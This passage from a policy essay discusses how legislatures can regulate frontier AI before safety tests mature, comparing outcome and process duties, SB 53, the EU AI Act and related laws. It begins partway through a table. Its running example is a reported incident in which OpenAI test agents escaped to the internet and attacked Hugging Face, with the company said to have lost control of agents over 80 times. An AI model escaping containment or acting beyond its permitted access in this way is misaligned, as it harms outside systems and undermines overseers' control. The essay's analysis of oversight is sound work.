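| Outdated threshold covering 20 models, 2 of them dangerous | 0 | −80 |
| Every model covered | 0 | −400 |

A threshold that misses nearly a third of the dangerous models and covers 13 harmless ones is still much better than no rule if the duty it imposes is light. With the heavier duty, the same threshold does more harm than good. Even a light duty stops being worthwhile if distillation and longer reasoning let most of the dangerous models fall below the threshold. The threshold would also be worth less if it gave officials false security. If they neglected the three dangerous models it missed, with a loss of 10 for each, its value would fall from 50 to 20.

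Compliance proxies have to meet a higher standard, because a company that passes may be allowed to continue a harmful practice and has every reason to target the measured number. They are most useful when gaming one measure makes another worse, as with China's paired tests of refusals, and when the public can see how little a pass means. New York City's audits make this hard to see. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not appear to include the number of people in each group.

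A legislature can also correct for the gaps in a compute threshold by letting a regulator designate models that fall below it, as the EU does with the Commission. But to designate a model like ESM3, the Commission would have to show what the model can do, which would require the kind of evaluation it can skip when it relies on the threshold.

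## AI duties that can apply before tests are mature

Legislators who cannot yet rely on evaluations can choose duties that depend less on them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A legislature that wanted to prevent another such attack could write either of these clauses:

- *Outcome duty:* A developer must keep the chance that a model under test breaks into an outside computer below 1 in 10,000 per test run.
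- *Process duty:* A developer must publish its rules for confining models under test, keep records of their internet activity, and report any break-in to the state within 72 hours of discovering it.

An official needs to know the probability of a break-in to enforce the outcome duty. By the rule given earlier for tests with no failures, the developer would need some 30,000 runs without a break-in to show that it had met the limit. It would probably have to repeat those runs for its next model, which might be better at escaping. A single break-in wouldn't prove a violation, because a developer exactly at the limit would expect an average of one in every 10,000 runs.

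An official needs the published rules, the records and two dates to enforce the process duty. The legislature must define a "break-in", but nobody has to estimate how likely one is. Some measurement is still necessary, because a developer can report only what it detects. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A developer could also comply fully with the process duty and still have frequent break-ins, though the state would know about them.

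### Why ignorance is a reason to require records

Casper and colleagues treat limited knowledge as a reason for process duties, even where it justifies postponing other rules. They list 15 duties and institutions that a government could introduce without first deciding which AI risks are real. These include registering models, reporting on security, documenting how to shut a system down, and protecting whistleblowers.

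Casper and colleagues argue partly that if the law required every developer to assess and record its risks, careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage for doing so. Lawyers often advise companies not to record dangers in emails or memos, because an injured person's lawyer may later show those records to a jury. Ford lost a well-known American case over the safety of its Pinto car partly because of its internal documents. A developer that looks hard for faults may therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never looks. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, putting pressure on the least careful company. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 had such a rule. They judged that the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals, South Korea three, and the United States only one, by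 having a government AI institute.

Supporters of these duties reply to complaints about the paperwork burden that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. This is less convincing for small developers, and lawyers could still write the records to reveal as little as possible.

### Laws that started without mature tests

| Law | Start | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
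| EU bans | 2 February 2025 | No social scoring, no emotion recognition at work or school, no mass scraping of faces for recognition databases, and other bans | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Keep technical documents and summarise training data; for the most advanced models, also evaluate them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
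| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Tell users about AI and label its output; manage the risks of the largest models and of sensitive uses | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much like SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

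Many bans, like process duties, can apply before tests are mature, because they depend on what a system is for. The EU's AI Act bans software that judges workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector who finds a call centre using such software does not need to know how well it works. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers gave "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition as one reason for restricting it, so weak measurement was an argument for the ban. The Act's ban on manipulative AI is harder to enforce, because officials must show that a system materially distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

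The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using methods that reflect "the state of the art", but it doesn't specify the tests. Until a European standard exists, developers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer writes its own safety framework, including the level of risk it will accept, and sends the Commission a report on each model before release. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but must still meet the Act's duties.

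The code was late too. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. Dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and the duties began 23 days after the code appeared, which left developers very little time to study it. By contrast, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late. The Commission had an easier task with general-purpose models, since they come from far fewer companies, and it could not fine any of those companies for the first year.

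South Korea also started the duties before the penalties. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as health care and lending must arrange human oversight and keep records. A company that ignored these duties in 2026 broke the law, but the government had promised not to fine it that year. The grace period gives companies time to ask questions about obligations already in force, although a company that expects it to be extended has little reason to hurry.

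SB 53 grew out of an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) called "trust but verify", in which developers design their own safety practices and government checks what they say about them. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law requires the report on a new model to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

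According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements to California's, except that Illinois added outside audits. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to follow and publish safety frameworks.

### What the laws had produced by late 2026

The most visible result is a set of published frameworks, though SB 53 is only partly responsible for them. Anthropic released one written for the law in December 2025, but the leading developers had been publishing safety policies voluntarily for some time. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer that already puts the required information about a new model in its *model card*, the document that accompanies a release, counts as having complied.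 The law mainly adds a penalty for developers that make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks.

The frameworks were not very good when SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for twelve companies' frameworks, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so the weaker companies could have improved a lot by copying the others, without any new science. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. These frameworks predate the law taking effect, so the scores are a baseline and can't show whether it improved anything.

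Incident reports are harder to judge because the public cannot see them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law, partly because describing a security hole may help an attacker. ObjectSecurity's *CA SB 53* says the state will publish its first yearly summary in 2027, with the reports anonymised and combined across companies. New York's duties had not begun by late 2026, and by then the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

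SB 53's first major test went badly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, but the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The threshold had nothing to do with the difficulty of testing AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face both knew about the break-in, and an earlier draft of the bill had defined some kinds of incident more broadly.

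### Required, voluntary and compelled disclosure

OpenAI published an account of the attack even though no disclosure rule required it to, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The public learned about the attack from this voluntary account, but Hugging Face also knew what had happened, and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret.

Voluntary disclosure is better than none, but it makes companies hard to compare. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents involving Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. If one company publishes twenty incidents and another publishes two, the first may have more dangerous models, better monitoring or a more open disclosure policy. Requiring all companies to report under the same rules would remove the differences in disclosure policy, and requiring them to keep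 records of their models' activity would help reduce the differences in monitoring.

The state obtained more information by investigating. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond public posts and redacted messages. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. No court has yet tested these allegations. San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring.

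The Attorney General brought the case under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are far older than modern AI. Under unfair competition law, a company's voluntary promises can become evidence against it. This makes published frameworks more useful, since officials can compare them with what the company did. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, unless another law requires them to publish something specific.

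### How to write a law before its tests exist

Legislators can draft a law in several ways that keep it from depending on tests or standards that may arrive late. Each way makes companies less certain about what they must do, or makes it less clear who is responsible for the result.

With a *fixed fallback date*, a duty begins on a set day even if the standards are unfinished, so nobody can stop the law by delaying a standards committee. But a company may have to comply before it knows what an official will accept. The legislature can also postpone the date again, and companies that expect this may delay preparing to comply.

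An *official specification* can fill the gap if a standard is late. The EU gave the Commission the power to write one for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, so it could have set binding common rules if the code of practice had not been ready or adequate by August 2025. Companies would know what to do, and voters would know which public body was responsible for a bad rule. But officials may know less than the committee they replace, and a rule written in a hurry could require the wrong test. Officials can also easily leave the power unused if the law says only that they "may" use it, so a legislature that is serious about the deadline could require them to use it.

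A *state-of-the-art clause* requires whatever methods are best at the time. Legislators then don't have to rewrite the law each time researchers improve a test, much as with the American drug law of 1938, which required "all methods reasonably applicable". However, companies cannot be sure what the clause requires until a regulator or court decides. In AI, the few companies that build the leading models also develop many of the best ways to test them. They therefore have a large influence on the standard by which officials will judge them, and a poor test may count as the state of the art if they all test poorly.

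The legislature may instead *delegate the details to an agency*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that an agency should be able to change which models and developers a federal law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably correct SB 53 itself, but Congress may take years to amend a law even when its members agree it is out of date. Delegation makes the law faster to correct, but it gives important choices to unelected officials, and a new administration may reverse those choices without a vote in Congress.

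*Scheduled review* leaves the decision with legislators. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The attack on Hugging Face came about six months earlier, so the review would have been a natural time to fix the definition of an incident. But the legislature does not have to follow the agency's advice, and companies must plan for rules that might change every year. A stronger version would add a sunset clause, so that legislators had to vote.

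The most powerful device is to place the burden of proof on the developer, because that burden often decides the case when tests are weak. Suppose a law forbids releasing an agent that breaks out of its permitted area more than once in 10,000 runs, and a developer has 3,000 test runs without a breakout. The true rate could be zero or as high as about 1 in 1,000, so the tests can't show whether the agent meets the limit. It therefore stays off the market if the developer has to prove that it is safe enough, but goes on sale if the government has to prove that it is too dangerous.

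Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before release protects the public from dangers that nobody can yet measure, as the thalidomide case showed. But if no developer can supply the proof, the law becomes a ban that the legislature never voted for, or officials start making exceptions for reasons they don't publish. Legislators can limit these problems by reserving the requirement for models whose release would be hard to reverse, and by setting a deadline for officials to decide.

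### Are process duties just diluted rules?

Critics of process duties have a strong objection to SB 53, which judges developers against frameworks they write themselves. Suppose company A promises to disconnect every experimental model from the internet, while company B promises "appropriate" precautions. If both leave a connection open, A has clearly broken its framework but B can argue that it has not, so the law punishes the company that made the clearer promise. The reports are also difficult to compare because each developer can choose its own tests, token budgets and terms for risk.

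Whether SB 53 is a diluted law depends on what legislators dropped from SB 1047, the earlier bill. The Carnegie Endowment partly attributes the shift in state bills from liability to transparency to the controversy over SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how much lighter SB 53 is. SB 1047 would have required safety measures before training began and incident reports within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. SB 53 focuses on the release of models, allows 15 days for incident reports and caps fines at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

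Legislators then weakened the process duties in SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The amendments also made developers' assessments of internal use confidential and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Officials could have enforced all the original clauses without better AI tests, so weak measurement does not explain the changes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry.

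SB 53 is therefore a diluted law, but not because it consists of process duties, which can be strict. The 72-hour clause at the start of this section would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, with no exception for incidents in which nobody got hurt. That clause would be dilution only if the legislature had adopted it in place of an outcome duty it could enforce.

Supporters reply that disclosure produces the evidence for stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it lets a government learn about AI risks before committing to detailed rules. They call the law a first step and say California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free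 markets, also describes compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports them. After it became public, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. In September, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In a letter published by the California Senate, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois cited the attack and urged AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing development. A December bill in California, the Assure Act, would bring outside safety auditors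 into the major companies and extend the state's rules to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

News of the attack increased the pressure for stricter rules, but SB 53 did not produce that news. The episode is therefore evidence that disclosure in general is useful, but not yet that this law is. By late 2026, no report required by SB 53 was publicly known to have led to a stricter rule.

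An older American law is a clearer example. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. Many factories had never measured this, so the law let them use reasonable estimates. According to the first national figures, factories released about 2.7 billion pounds of these chemicals into the air in 1987. In 1990 Congress ordered limits on 189 air pollutants. Under the previous law, the Environmental Protection Agency had to decide what level of each pollutant was safe, and in twenty years it had set limits for only seven. The 1990 law instead based the first limits on what the cleanest factories already achieved. Bhopal and a supportive president also helped the law pass, but the figures gave Congress the first national total of these releases.

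Those estimates were crude, but Congress could add them up because every factory reported the same chemicals in pounds per year. Legislators could set similar reporting rules for AI before a valid safety test exists. They could require every developer to report the number of test runs, the token budget, which safeguards were switched on, who ran the tests, and how many times a model got out of its test environment. They could do this before deciding how many escapes are too many.
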